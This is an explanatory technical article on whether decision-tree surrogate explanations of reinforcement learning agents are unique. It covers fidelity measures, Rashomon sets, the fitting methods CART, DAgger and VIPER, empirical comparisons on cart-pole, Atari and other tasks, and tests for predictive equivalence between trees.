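# Are surrogate explanations of a reinforcement learning policy unique?

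## What a surrogate explanation is and what it would mean for it to be unique

In reinforcement learning, a computer program learns by trial and error which actions to take in an environment. Many of these programs are neural networks, functions with thousands or more adjustable numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers why the program acts as it does. A common remedy is to fit a second, simpler model, called a surrogate, to the program's actions and read that model instead. The surrogate is often a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no tests.

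Fitting a tree produces one tree, but it does not show whether other trees would have matched the program just as well, or whether those trees would have led a reader to different conclusions.

### Agents, policies and surrogates

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sets out the standard vocabulary. A *state* is the information available at one time step, usually a list of numbers called features. The learner chooses an *action*, arrives in a new state and receives a *reward*, a single number. The rewards from one run (an episode) add up to the *return*, and learning aims to maximize the expected return. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each state. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes the policy, and "agent" here means the trained network.

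Cart-pole is a standard practice problem in which the learner pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole standing on it from falling. Four features describe the state: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity (how fast it is turning). *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Vos and Verwer, 2024) uses a version in which the learner gets one point for every time step the pole is still up, so the return is the number of steps survived.

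Researchers can get a policy that people can read by learning one from the start, or by training a network and then fitting a surrogate to it. Saulières lists 34 works that fit surrogates, 17 of them with decision trees. *ORCAID* (2026), a method for extracting rules from deep agents, counts surrogates among *post-hoc* explanations, which come after training, and describes them as emphasising the link between individual states and actions rather than long-term behaviour or the influence of training.

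### What people read from a tree

Each internal node of an ordinary decision tree compares one feature with a threshold. To find the action for a state, a reader starts at the top node (the root), goes left or right depending on each comparison, and stops at a leaf, which gives the action.

Vos and Verwer show a cart-pole tree with only four leaves that balances the pole. They trained it directly, with no network behind it, so it is a policy in its own right and not a surrogate, but a surrogate tree has the same form. In outline, the tree first tests which way the pole is turning and then which way it leans. With thresholds invented for illustration (angles in radians, negative to the left), such a tree could be:

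- If the pole is turning left, push left when its angle is at most 0.02, otherwise push right.
- If the pole is turning right, push left when its angle is at most −0.02, otherwise push right.

A reader can see at once which features matter, because the tree tests the pole's angle and angular velocity but never the cart's position or velocity. *Towards Interpretable-AI Policies Induction using Evolutionary Nonlinear Decision Trees* (2020) similarly concludes, from a cart-pole tree with curved rather than straight splits, that the policy does not need the cart's velocity to choose a direction.

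Readers also pay attention to the order of the tests. Every state passes through the root, so it is natural to treat the root test as the most important. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) presents a larger cart-pole tree, again trained directly, with 59 nodes and the root test "pole velocity ≤ −0.800". The paper locates the main logic in the upper levels, which mostly test the pole's angle and angular velocity.

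Finally, the path from root to leaf gives a rule for a single action. If the pole leans right by 0.05 and is turning right, the illustrative tree gives "push right, because the pole is turning right and its angle is above −0.02". *Toward Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Linear Model U-Trees* (2018) extracts such rules from a surrogate, including one to push right if the pole tilts right with a velocity below 0.5. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses the tests in a surrogate tree to answer "why" questions about an agent's actions.

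These are all facts about the tree. Applying them to the agent requires a further premise, which Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) state in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*: if the tree is a good approximation, it "mirrors the computation performed by the blackbox model". Their cart-pole example is a good test of this premise. They built the controller without a neural network, by dividing the state space into cells and computing the best policy with value iteration, which repeatedly updates an estimate of how good each cell is. They then fitted a 15-node tree to this policy.

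They read from the tree that the controller's action depends on the cart's position, although the physics of balancing is the same everywhere on the track. They suggest this is because the simulation always starts from a similar position, which makes cart position and cart velocity highly correlated, so the controller can use either in place of the other. They warn that the controller may not generalise well if the starting position changes substantially.

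The same study includes a second surrogate of the same controller, a short list of if-then rules called a decision set. Its rules test pole angle, cart velocity and cart position, but not pole velocity. In the questionnaire for the tree, readers work out an action from pole velocity, pole angle and cart position. So the two surrogates point to different features. Bastani and colleagues also compared each surrogate's answers to three questions with the true answers for the controller, and every answer matched for both surrogates. Three questions are a small test, and evidently not enough to choose between the two. The tree was still preferable because it matched the controller's actions much more often, but the choice is harder when surrogates match equally well.

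### Fidelity, and the distribution behind it

The usual measure of the match is *fidelity*. For an agent with policy $\pi$ and a surrogate tree $T$,

$$F(T) = P\big(T(s) = \pi(s)\big), \qquad s \sim d,$$

where $d$ is a stated probability distribution over states. In words, it is the share of states, drawn from $d$, on which tree and agent choose the same action. Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trace the definition to work by Andrews, Diederich and Tickle in 1995 on rules extracted from neural networks.

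A fidelity figure means little unless the distribution $d$ is specified. Dahlin and colleagues use two distributions. For small problems, they compare the tree with the agent on an evenly spaced grid over the whole state space. The grid for mountain car, which has two features, has 100 steps in each direction. When the space is too large for a grid, they use a validation set of recorded states. A third choice is the distribution of *visited states*, the states that a policy reaches when it runs, weighted by how often it reaches them. VIPER, the tree-fitting algorithm from *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018), samples its training states this way.

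Fidelity can depend a good deal on which states are used to measure it. Suppose that a tree and a cart-pole agent agree whenever the pole leans by 10 degrees or less, and disagree beyond that. On an even grid of angles up to 12 degrees either side, they disagree on one sixth of the states, so fidelity is about 0.83. But a skilled agent hardly ever lets the pole lean more than 10 degrees. If it does so in one visited state in a thousand, fidelity on visited states is 0.999. Both figures are correct, but the second mainly describes normal running and barely reflects the moments when the pole is about to fall, which are probably the ones a safety reviewer cares about most.

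Fidelity also differs from return. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) reports both for surrogates of agents that play Atari games. In MsPacman, a logistic regression (a weighted sum of features turned into probabilities) had a fidelity of 82.9% to its agent but played poorly. In RoadRunner, a decision tree with a fidelity of only 54.7% slightly outscored its agent. The games and agents differ, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it shows that neither measure can substitute for the other, and that a surrogate that plays well may still be a poor account of the agent.

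### The Rashomon set

The set of near-equal surrogates has a standard name. Let $\mathcal{T}$ be a class of models, such as all trees with at most 16 leaves, let $L$ be a loss (a score for error) and let $T^*$ be the model in the class with the lowest loss. The *Rashomon set* for a tolerance $\varepsilon \ge 0$ is

$$R(\varepsilon) = \{\,T \in \mathcal{T} : L(T) \le L(T^*) + \varepsilon\,\}.$$

*Can we Agree?* (Poiret, Grigis and colleagues, 2023) gives the definition in this form for ordinary classifiers. For surrogates the natural loss is $1 - F(T)$, and the condition becomes $F(T) \ge F(T^*) - \varepsilon$. If the best tree has a fidelity of 0.97 and the tolerance is 0.01, the set contains every tree in the class with a fidelity of at least 0.96. The set therefore depends on the class of trees, on the tolerance and, through $F$, on $d$.

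The name comes from *Rashomon*, Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, which presents one crime from four conflicting perspectives. The statistician Leo Breiman brought the term into data modelling in 2001. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) recounts that he was pointing to the existence of many good models with similar error rates. Breiman observed that these models can differ in which variables are important.

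Ganesh and colleagues argue for a wider definition, under which two models belong to the same set if they are close on every measure used to select them, not just on one loss. This suits surrogates of agents, because an engineer may well want both high fidelity and high return. Adding the return requirement can only shrink the set, but it may still leave many trees.

### Three senses of "unique"

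For a fixed agent, distribution $d$, class of trees and tolerance, the explanation is unique if every tree in the Rashomon set leads to the same answer to the reader's question. Whether this holds depends on which of three questions the reader has.

A surrogate is unique *as a function* if every tree in the set chooses the same action in every state. High fidelity does not guarantee this. Two trees that each match the agent on 96% of states can differ from each other on as many as 8% if their errors occur in different states. The states where they differ are *disagreement states*. The trees may also disagree in states that $d$ does not cover, because fidelity on visited states does not limit what a tree does in states the agent never visits.

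A surrogate meets the stronger requirement of being unique *as a tree* if every member of the set has the same tests, with the same thresholds, in the same order. The illustrative cart-pole tree can be rearranged to test the angle first. The new tree pushes left if the angle is at most −0.02, pushes right if it is above 0.02, and otherwise pushes in the direction the pole is turning. It also has four leaves and gives the same action as the original in every state, so the two trees are *predictively equivalent*, but its root tests the angle while the original's root tests the turning. A reader who takes the root to be the agent's main consideration would draw a different conclusion from each tree, and measuring the agent's actions could not show which is right.

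*Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies* (2021) notes that surrogates generated with some randomness can represent the same policy inconsistently. *CDT* (2020), which studies trees that imitate agents, states that "fidelity is not sufficient for reliable interpretations" and also calls for stability, meaning that trees fitted under the same settings should be similar.

In the remaining sense, a surrogate is unique *as a description of what the agent relies on* if only one account of the features behind the agent's actions is compatible with the evidence. Fidelity is weak evidence of this, because $F$ depends on the agent's actions and not on how the network arrives at them. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) found neural network policies that visit the same states and take the same actions there, but differ in their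 *feature attributions*, scores for how much each input feature influences a network's output. They use "Rashomon set" more narrowly, for policies with identical behaviour but different internals. Their result concerns agents, but it implies that any surrogate tree has the same fidelity to two such networks on the states they visit. Even if only one tree fit well, it could not correctly describe both networks where they rely on different features.

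Conversely, the trees in a Rashomon set might differ in shape, and even in some of their actions, while every one of them tests the angle of the pole. These differences don't matter to a reader who only wants to know whether a good surrogate can do without the angle, because none of them does. This doesn't show whether the network itself relies on the angle. Finding that out requires an *intervention*, which means changing the angle and seeing whether the network's action changes.

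How much this matters depends on what a person uses the tree for. Someone who only wants a rough idea of the agent's behaviour loses little if another tree would have served as well. Someone who has to approve the agent faces a greater risk. If cart position and velocity moved together in the data, one tree might never test position while another with the same fidelity does. A person who saw only the first tree could conclude that the cart can safely start anywhere on the track, even though the agent might depend on position. An engineer debugging a fall can find one rule for the push that caused it in one tree and a different rule in another.

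A wrong explanation matters most in repair, because the engineer changes something based on it. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a review of open problems in the field, warns from experience with ordinary classifiers that post-hoc explanations are often incorrect or incomplete. If the tree tests position but the network was using velocity instead, an engineer who recalibrates the position sensor because of the tree will have fixed nothing.

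## How a decision tree is fitted to a trained agent

Fitting a surrogate is ordinary supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples with known answers. Here the examples are states and the answers are the agent's actions. In the simplest procedure, an engineer runs the trained agent in its environment, records each state and the action the agent took there, and gives these pairs to a program that grows a decision tree. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) fits one tree to each of several communicating agents. It uses 100,000 such pairs from 1,000 episodes and measures fidelity on a held-out set of 20,000.

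Each step involves choices that have nothing to do with the agent, and different choices can produce different trees.

### Growing the tree with CART

Most of this work uses CART (Classification and Regression Trees), an algorithm that Breiman and three colleagues published in 1984. CART starts with all the recorded states in one group and tries splitting them on every feature at every useful threshold. It keeps the split that leaves the two new groups purest, then repeats the process within each group. It stops splitting a group when all its states have the same action, or when the tree reaches a size limit.

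A common measure of purity is the Gini impurity. If a share $p_a$ of the states in a group has action $a$, the impurity is

$$G = 1 - \sum_a p_a^2 .$$

It is 0 when every state in the group has the same action, and 0.5 when two actions are equally common.

In an invented example, an agent pushes left in 50 cart-pole states and right in another 50. Testing which way the pole is turning puts 45 left pushes and 5 right pushes in one group, and the reverse in the other. Each group has an impurity of $1 - 0.9^2 - 0.1^2 = 0.18$. Testing which way the pole leans gives a 44 to 6 split instead, with a slightly higher impurity of about 0.21, so CART puts the turning test at the root. If the two tests' counts were swapped in a second recording of the same agent, CART would put the leaning test at the root and choose every later test from differently divided groups. The two trees could still match the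 agent about equally well.

CART is greedy, so it never checks whether a slightly worse first test would have led to a better tree. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* defines its surrogate as the tree with the fewest mismatches among all trees up to a given depth, but CART may not find that tree. Other algorithms search for it exhaustively, and some can also list the trees with nearly as few mismatches.

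### Compounding errors and DAgger

Fitting a tree once to the agent's own episodes is known as *behaviour cloning*. Its weakness is that even rare errors add up over an episode when the tree runs in the agent's place. Suppose a tree matches a cart-pole agent on 99% of the states the agent visits. If the errors were independent, the chance of a 500-step episode without a mismatch would be $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7%.

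One wrong push by the tree rarely drops the pole, but it leads to a slightly different state from the one the agent would have reached. After a few such errors, the pole may lean further than it ever did in the recorded episodes. The tree was fitted without examples of such states, so it takes whatever action the leaf for that region contains. More errors follow, and each can move the pole further from the recorded states.

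Ross, Gordon and Bagnell addressed this problem with DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). To fit a surrogate tree with DAgger, the engineer starts with behaviour cloning, then runs the tree, collects the states it reaches, and looks up what the agent would have done in each. The engineer adds these new pairs to the old ones, uses CART to grow a new tree from all the data, and repeats the cycle. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains that the training data gradually shift towards the states that the learner reaches. According to *Global overview of Imitation Learning* (2018), the main benefit is that the learner learns to recover from past mistakes.

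DAgger was originally meant to train a learner that performed well, not to explain an expert. Its inventors tested it on a racing game, with a human driver as the expert, and on Super Mario Bros., with a near-optimal planning program as the expert. A surrogate has to describe the agent, which is a different goal, and methods built on DAgger often pursue both goals at once.

### VIPER

DAgger in its basic form counts every mismatch equally, even though some have almost no effect and others end the episode. Bastani and colleagues built VIPER to account for this.

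VIPER uses the agent's estimates of what its actions are worth. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the return to expect from state $s$ if the agent takes action $a$ once and then follows its own policy, and let $V^*(s)$ be the return to expect if it follows its own policy from the start. (The star marks the agent's values and doesn't mean that the agent is optimal.) If a tree $T$ is in control in state $s$, its loss there is

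$$\ell(s,T) = V^*(s) - Q^*(s,T(s)).$$

The loss is zero when the tree takes the agent's action or a different action that is just as good, and negative when the tree's action is better than the agent's.

Bastani and colleagues prove that, over an episode of fixed length, the expected sum of these losses in the states the tree visits equals the agent's expected return minus the tree's. If a tree makes three choices with a loss of 0.1 each and one with a loss of 8, its expected return is 8.3 lower than the agent's.

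VIPER doesn't change CART to minimise this loss. It changes the data that CART receives, by drawing each recorded state with a probability proportional to the weight

$$w(s) = V^*(s) - \min_a Q^*(s,a),$$

which is the most that a single wrong action could cost in that state.

Suppose that in one cart-pole state the agent's action has a value of 10 and the other action has a value of 9.9, so the state's weight is the difference, 0.1. In a second state the values are 10 and 2, so the weight is 8, and VIPER draws this state 80 times as often as the first. If the data contain 1,000 states of the first kind and only 10 of the second, the critical states of the second kind make up about 1% of the data but about 44% of the sample that CART fits the tree to.

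When there are more than two actions, the weight can overstate the loss from a mistake. If the actions have values of 10, 9.9 and 2, the weight is 8, but a tree that confuses the two good actions loses only 0.1. When every action has the same value, the weight is zero and VIPER never samples the state. The tree's action there then depends on neighbouring states, so a reader can learn little from the tree about what the agent does there.

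Some agents output action probabilities and have no Q-function. For these, VIPER substitutes the logarithm of the probability that the agent takes the action:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s).$$

If we take $V^*$ to be the value of the most likely action, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a weight of about 2.2, while 0.55 and 0.45 give about 0.2. The substitute comes from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, a form of training in which better actions get higher probabilities. For an agent trained another way, the weight may reflect how strongly the agent favors its action more than how much the action matters.

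The whole algorithm is a loop:

1. Run the current policy for $M$ episodes. In the first round this is the agent, and afterwards it is the latest tree.
2. Pair each visited state with the agent's action and add the pairs to the data from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a new sample from all the data, using the weights.
4. Grow a tree from this sample with CART.
5. After $N$ rounds, compare the $N$ trees by cross-validation and return the best one.

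Bastani and colleagues fitted decision trees to an agent that plays the Atari game Pong perfectly, using 80 rounds of 10 episodes each. The smallest tree with a perfect score had 769 nodes when fitted with VIPER and 7,967 when fitted with unweighted DAgger. At a score of 20 out of 21, the sizes were 127 and 3,459. Two surrogates with the same return can therefore differ tenfold in size just because one method weights the states and the other doesn't.

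Theory also supports the weights. The bound on how far DAgger can fall short of the agent includes a factor for the most reward that one wrong action can lose, which in cart-pole can be all the reward left in the episode. Weighting by value removes this factor, which helps as long as the learner is accurate in the critical states. But the proof requires a bowl-shaped (convex) loss, which decision trees don't have, so VIPER uses the procedure without the guarantee.

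### Seven choices that can change the tree

Someone who fits a surrogate has to settle at least seven things:

- Which states go into the training data. They can come from the agent's episodes, from the tree's episodes or from random sampling. Engelhardt, Oedingen and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Oblique Decision Trees Deliver Explainable RL Models*, compared all three.
- How much each state counts. DAgger treats the states alike and VIPER weights them by value. VIPER also applies its weights through a random draw, whereas Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, attach the same weights directly to the training examples.
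- Which features the tree may test. The Pong agent that Bastani and colleagues imitated looks at images, but their tree tests only quantities such as the position and velocity of the ball and the paddle. If the agent responds to something else on the screen, this tree cannot show it.
- How deep the tree may grow. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, trees have about 1,800 tests at depth 15 and about 4,200 at depth 20. Few people would read that many, so the paper counts how often each feature appears (the distance to the nearest target accounts for 18% of the tests). A count like this depends on all the other choices too.
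- What kind of test to allow. Ordinary CART trees are *axis-parallel*, because each test compares one feature with a threshold. *Oblique* trees compare a weighted sum of several features with a threshold, and Saulières also lists trees with non-linear tests.
- The random seed. It can affect how episodes start, which states VIPER draws, and which test CART keeps when two are tied. Engelhardt and colleagues found that their oblique trees varied so much with the seed that they grew ten each time and kept the one with the highest return.
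- Which tree to keep from the loop. VIPER keeps the best in cross-validation, Engelhardt and colleagues keep the one with the highest return, and Kohler and colleagues keep the last.

Refitting experiments measure how much a tree changes when only the sample or the random seed changes. The comparison by Engelhardt and colleagues already shows the effect of the first choice, the source of the states.

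### Three ways to generate the training data

Engelhardt and colleagues worked on seven small control problems. They used one trained agent per problem and gave each method the same total of 30,000 samples.

The first method records the agent's own episodes. If the agent is skilled, these episodes make poor training data. The agent spends most of its time in a small region of the state space, such as where the pole is nearly upright, so repetitive samples from that region far outnumber the rest. It also avoids bad situations, so the data contain no examples of how to recover from one.

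The second method draws states at random. The researchers find the range of each feature in the agent's episodes, widen it, and sample each feature uniformly from its widened range. They then record the network's action in each sampled state. Some of these states may be physically impossible. The pendulum problem, for example, describes an angle by its sine and cosine, and two numbers drawn separately would usually not match any angle. The researchers avoided this by drawing the angle first and computing its sine and cosine, but less obvious constraints can go unnoticed.

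The third method is iterative and closely resembles DAgger. It starts with 20,000 samples from the agent. Each round then adds 1,000 states from the episodes of the best tree so far, again paired with the agent's actions.

The researchers tried depths from 1 to 10, and the table gives the smallest depth at which a tree solved each problem. A tree solved a problem if its average return over 100 episodes reached a set threshold.

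| Problem | Axis-parallel, agent's episodes | Axis-parallel, iterative | Oblique, agent's episodes | Oblique, random box | Oblique, iterative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 1 | 1 | 1 | none | 1 |
| Cart-pole | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Cart-pole swing-up | none | none | none | none | 7 |
| Lunar lander | none | none | none | 2 | 2 |
| Mountain car | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Mountain car, continuous | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 (unstable) | 1 |
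| Pendulum | none | 7 | 9 | 6 | 5 |

The effect is largest in lunar lander, in which a spacecraft has to touch down safely. No oblique tree up to depth 10 solved it when fitted to states from the agent's episodes, but a tree with three tests was enough when the states came from either of the other methods. An engineer who had tried only states from the agent's episodes might have concluded that this agent's policy was too complicated for a small tree.

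Random sampling failed on acrobot and needed a deeper tree on mountain car. A plot of the mountain car agent's action at every position and speed shows a region where the network accelerates to the right, although no episode ever goes there. The random samples included this region, so the trees learned those actions in place of useful ones. Such a tree does describe the network, but it covers states that never occur in normal running, which a tree fitted to visited states leaves out.

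The kind of test also changes what a reader learns. The oblique cart-pole tree has a single test:

$$4.904\,x - 0.183\,v + 19.150\,\theta + 1.520\,\omega \le -0.0003,$$

where $x$ and $v$ are the cart's position and velocity, and $\theta$ and $\omega$ are the pole's angle and angular velocity. Engelhardt and colleagues varied each weight and watched the return. The angle mattered most and the cart's velocity least. When they set the velocity's weight to zero and repeated the analysis, the results were essentially the same. So one surrogate mentions the cart's velocity, another leaves it out, and both balance the pole. They also found that in many other tests the largest weight did not belong to the feature that mattered most for the return, so a reader can't rank the features by looking at the weights.

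These analyses measure the tree's return, not its fidelity to the agent, so they show which features the tree needs to do the task. The agent may rely on other features.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

The problems in the 2023 study are small. Kohler and colleagues ran a larger comparison, with roughly 40,000 surrogates of existing agents for classic control problems, simulated robots and Atari games. They wrote a single algorithm that can run as behaviour cloning, DAgger or the value-weighted form used in VIPER, depending on its settings. They used it to fit linear models, axis-parallel trees, oblique trees and small neural networks.

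Kohler and colleagues found that DAgger gave higher returns than behaviour cloning on both the control problems and the robots. On the Atari games, they compared only DAgger and its value-weighted form, and the weighted form did better. Not every agent allows this weighting. The method cannot handle the robot agents' continuous actions, and some of the other agents have no Q-function. Kohler and colleagues did not use VIPER's log-probability substitute for the agents without one. The type of agent can therefore limit the choice of weights.

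No class of surrogate was best on every task. Small neural networks tended to earn the highest returns on the control problems, and trees on the Atari games. When Kohler and colleagues also considered how easy a surrogate is to read, estimated from its size and running time, a neural network offered the best trade-off for lunar lander and a tree for Pong. On the robot tasks and the Atari games, surrogates on average earned well below the agent's return. The study compares returns, which are weak evidence of how accurately a surrogate describes its agent.

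SILVER chooses its training states differently. Li, Siddique and Cao introduced the method in 2025 for problems with two actions, and *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* extends it to Atari games. The extended method first computes Shapley values, a kind of feature attribution, for states from 1,000 episodes. It then groups these vectors of values into as many clusters as there are actions. For each pair of clusters, it finds the state closest to the boundary between them and labels it with the agent's action. MsPacman has 9 actions and therefore 36 pairs, so the surrogates for that game are trained on only 36 states. RoadRunner has 18 actions, which gives 153 states.

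SILVER selects training states in nearly the opposite way to VIPER. If the clusters correspond well to the actions, SILVER trains on states where the agent is close to switching from one action to another, while VIPER favors states where a wrong action would greatly reduce future reward. The two sets of states may overlap, but they don't have to. SILVER's trees also test 16 unnamed features that a neural network extracted from the screen. One tree for MsPacman first tests whether feature 12 is at most 14173.283, from which a reader can learn very little about the game.

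*ORCAID* handles continuous actions, such as how hard to push. It groups the visited states into clusters, picks cluster centres at random with equal probability, adds a little noise and records the agent's action at each resulting point. This keeps the samples near states that occur and prevents the most-visited regions from dominating the data. It then grows an oblique tree with a small linear formula in each leaf, merges similar neighbouring leaves into rules, and repeats the process in a DAgger loop.

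For mountain car, this produced only two rules, which performed as well as the agent. The rules are simple largely because the procedure drops a feature from a formula if doing so raises the error by less than a set amount. If two features are correlated, as cart position and cart velocity were in the earlier cart-pole example, the order in which the procedure tries them may determine which one stays in the formula.

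The paper compares ORCAID with CART trees and two other rule-learning methods, Cubist and RuleFit, on nine tasks. It reports averages over nine runs, using three seeds to train each agent and three to fit each surrogate. ORCAID's models performed at least as well as the others on most tasks and were usually smaller. These averages show that the method works reliably, but nine surrogates could earn similar returns with quite different rules.

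### When fidelity and return part

Exact matches are rare with continuous actions, so *ORCAID* measures fidelity by the average squared difference between the surrogate's action and the agent's. It reports that a smaller error did not always bring a higher return, because small deviations can build up and change what happens later. The double pendulum, with one pole balanced on another, was especially sensitive to these deviations.

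Bastani and colleagues built an environment in which the two measures give opposite results. The environment is a row of states, and the agent starts in the middle. In a version with nine states on each side, the agent goes left eight times and then down, where it collects a reward of 30. The right-hand end gives a slightly smaller reward, say 29.5, and the left-hand end gives none.

A surrogate that always goes left agrees with the agent in nine of the ten states it visits, so its fidelity on visited states is 90%, but it misses the turn and earns 0. One that always goes right agrees with the agent only in the last of the ten states it visits, where there is no other option. Its fidelity is 10%, but it earns 29.5, almost as much as the agent.

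Something similar may explain the results of the two SILVER surrogates described earlier. The MsPacman regression, which matched its agent well but played poorly, may have failed in the few states that matter, like the surrogate that always goes left. The RoadRunner tree must have differed from its agent mostly where this did no harm, or where its own action was better. The paper doesn't test these explanations. The RoadRunner tree's fidelity was only 54.7%, so a reader who used it to predict the agent's next action would be wrong almost half the time.

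Surrogates that outperform their agents are not unusual. Engelhardt and colleagues found this with their iterative oblique trees on six of the seven problems. They suggest that a small tree generalises better on mountain car because it has fewer parameters. Higher performance helps if the tree will replace the agent, but it makes the tree less suitable as an explanation, because a tree can only outperform the agent by acting differently somewhere. Engelhardt and colleagues chose the tree with the highest return, which can favour trees that correct the agent's mistakes. A safety reviewer would want to see those mistakes.

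A tree can earn the same return as the network it was fitted to and still behave differently. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026), a tree replaced a network that balances a pole with smoothly varying force. The tree balanced the pole for the full 1,000 steps in all 50 test episodes, as the network did in its own tests, but it switched rapidly between a few fixed levels of force. Such switching can wear out a motor, so an engineer who used the tree to judge wear would draw the wrong conclusion about the network.

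Bastani and colleagues found a more serious difference in a simplified version of Pong. A tree with 31 nodes matched its agent's perfect score, but they used a program that checks logical formulas to find a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the tree's paddle swings back and forth and can miss the ball. The agent did not fail from that position. One of the two repairs they tried added a new test at the top of the tree, so the root of the repaired tree deals with a rare fault that the agent never had.

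High fidelity can be just as uninformative if the data are too narrow. *ReShap* (2026), which also fits surrogates to Atari agents, leaves out one result each for MsPacman and RoadRunner because the recorded episodes contained fewer than two distinct actions. A tree with a single leaf would match such a recording perfectly without showing when the agent takes any other action.

An engineer can check for non-uniqueness with little extra work by keeping the trees grown during fitting. VIPER grew 80 trees for Pong and returned one. The iterative method of Engelhardt and colleagues grows 110 oblique trees in a run at a given depth, ten in each of eleven rounds, and also returns one. The engineer can measure each tree's fidelity on the same held-out states and compare those within a chosen tolerance of the best. If their root tests, features or actions differ, the published tree is one of several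 that the same run could have returned. Agreement is weaker evidence of uniqueness, because the trees share much of their training data and most of the seven choices.

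## Theory: what matching an agent's actions can and cannot determine

Even with unlimited recordings of an agent and a program that always found the best tree, several surrogates could match the agent equally well, for four reasons. Two trees can express the same rule in a different order, make the same number of mistakes but in different states, or agree in every state the agent visits and differ elsewhere. Finally, two networks that work differently can produce the same actions, so one tree fits both but cannot correctly describe how both work.

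### One rule, several trees

*Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (McTavish, Boner and colleagues, 2025) gives the smallest example of predictive equivalence, the rule "$x_1$ and $x_2$". Suppose a warehouse robot brakes exactly when there is an obstacle ahead and the robot is moving. One tree tests for an obstacle first, and tests for movement only if it finds one. Another tests for movement first. Both trees brake in the same states, so no recording of the robot's actions can distinguish them.

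The order of the tests still affects what a reader concludes, and not only through the root test. Gini importance, a common score that credits each feature with the impurity its tests remove, is higher here for whichever feature is tested second. If the four combinations of obstacle and movement are equally common, the impurity at the root is 0.375. In the tree that starts with the obstacle, the first test lowers the average impurity to 0.25 and the movement test removes the rest, so the obstacle scores 0.125 and movement scores 0.25. McTavish and colleagues point out that some other scores avoid this problem because they depend only on a tree's outputs. Permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values and measures the effect, is the same for both trees.

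The order also matters when a sensor fails. If the obstacle sensor gives no reading while the robot stands still, the tree that starts with the obstacle cannot get past its root, while the other tree correctly gives "don't brake".

McTavish and colleagues found many such duplicates among near-optimal trees for ordinary classification data. They detect them by rewriting each tree as a logical formula, an "or" of "and" conditions, and simplifying it as far as possible. Two trees are equivalent if their simplified formulas are the same. *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, 2025) objects that the simplification can take exponentially long. It also objects that some rules have more than one shortest formula, so a program that picks between them unpredictably could report two equivalent trees as different. McTavish and colleagues rule this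 out by requiring the program to make the same choices every time. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev reply that nobody has formally proved that the software involved does so.

They propose a simpler test that compares the leaves of the two trees directly:

1. Write each leaf as a range of values for every feature, together with the leaf's action. The path from the root gives the ranges.
2. Take one leaf from each tree, choosing two leaves with different actions.
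3. Check, one feature at a time, whether the two ranges overlap. If they overlap on every feature, some state reaches both leaves, and the trees disagree there.
4. Repeat this for every such pair. If no pair overlaps, the trees are equivalent.

The two illustrative cart-pole trees, one starting with the direction the pole is turning and the other with its angle, have four leaves each, two for each action. There are therefore eight ways to pair a leaf from the first tree with a leaf from the second that has a different action. In one pair, the first tree's leaf pushes left when the pole is turning left and its angle is at most 0.02, and the second tree's leaf pushes right when the angle is above 0.02. No angle satisfies both conditions, so the leaves don't overlap. The other seven pairs don't overlap either, because their angles or turning directions conflict, so the trees are equivalent.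 If the second tree's threshold were 0.03, the first pair would still not overlap, but another pair would. With the pole turning left at an angle between 0.02 and 0.03, the first tree would push right and the second left.

The leaf test is fast enough for realistic surrogates. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev built trees that are especially hard for the simplification method. That method took 2,789 seconds on a tree with 39 nodes, and on one with 45 nodes they stopped it after 150,000 seconds (almost two days). The leaf test took 3.7 seconds at 1,203 nodes and about eight minutes at 6,003. VIPER's tree that plays Pong perfectly has 769 nodes, so the test should handle it easily.

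Checking one feature at a time works for axis-parallel trees, but the leaves of an oblique tree have slanted sides, so the engineer has to check all the features together, for instance with linear programming. The test is strict, so trees with thresholds of 0.0200 and 0.0201 fail it, although the difference may never matter. It also covers every combination of feature values, including ones that cannot occur. So when two trees fail, the useful result is the region where they differ, and the engineer can count how many visited states lie in it.

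### Trees that make different mistakes

High fidelity limits how often two surrogates can disagree. Let $T_1$ and $T_2$ each have a fidelity of at least $1-\varepsilon$ to an agent with policy $\pi$, measured on the same distribution $d$. (Here $\varepsilon$ is the share of mismatches, not the tolerance of a Rashomon set.) Let $E_1$ be the set of states where $T_1$ differs from the agent, and $E_2$ the same for $T_2$. In any state outside both sets, each tree takes the agent's action, so the trees agree with each other. They can therefore disagree only inside $E_1$ or $E_2$:

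$$P\big(T_1(s) \neq T_2(s)\big) \le P(E_1 \cup E_2) \le P(E_1) + P(E_2) \le 2\varepsilon .$$

This gives the 8% mentioned earlier for two trees that each match the agent on 96% of states.

Disagreement reaches the full $2\varepsilon$ only when the two trees never err in the same state. If the agent has just two actions, trees that are both wrong must have chosen the same wrong action, so

$$P(T_1 \neq T_2) = P(E_1) + P(E_2) - 2P(E_1 \cap E_2).$$

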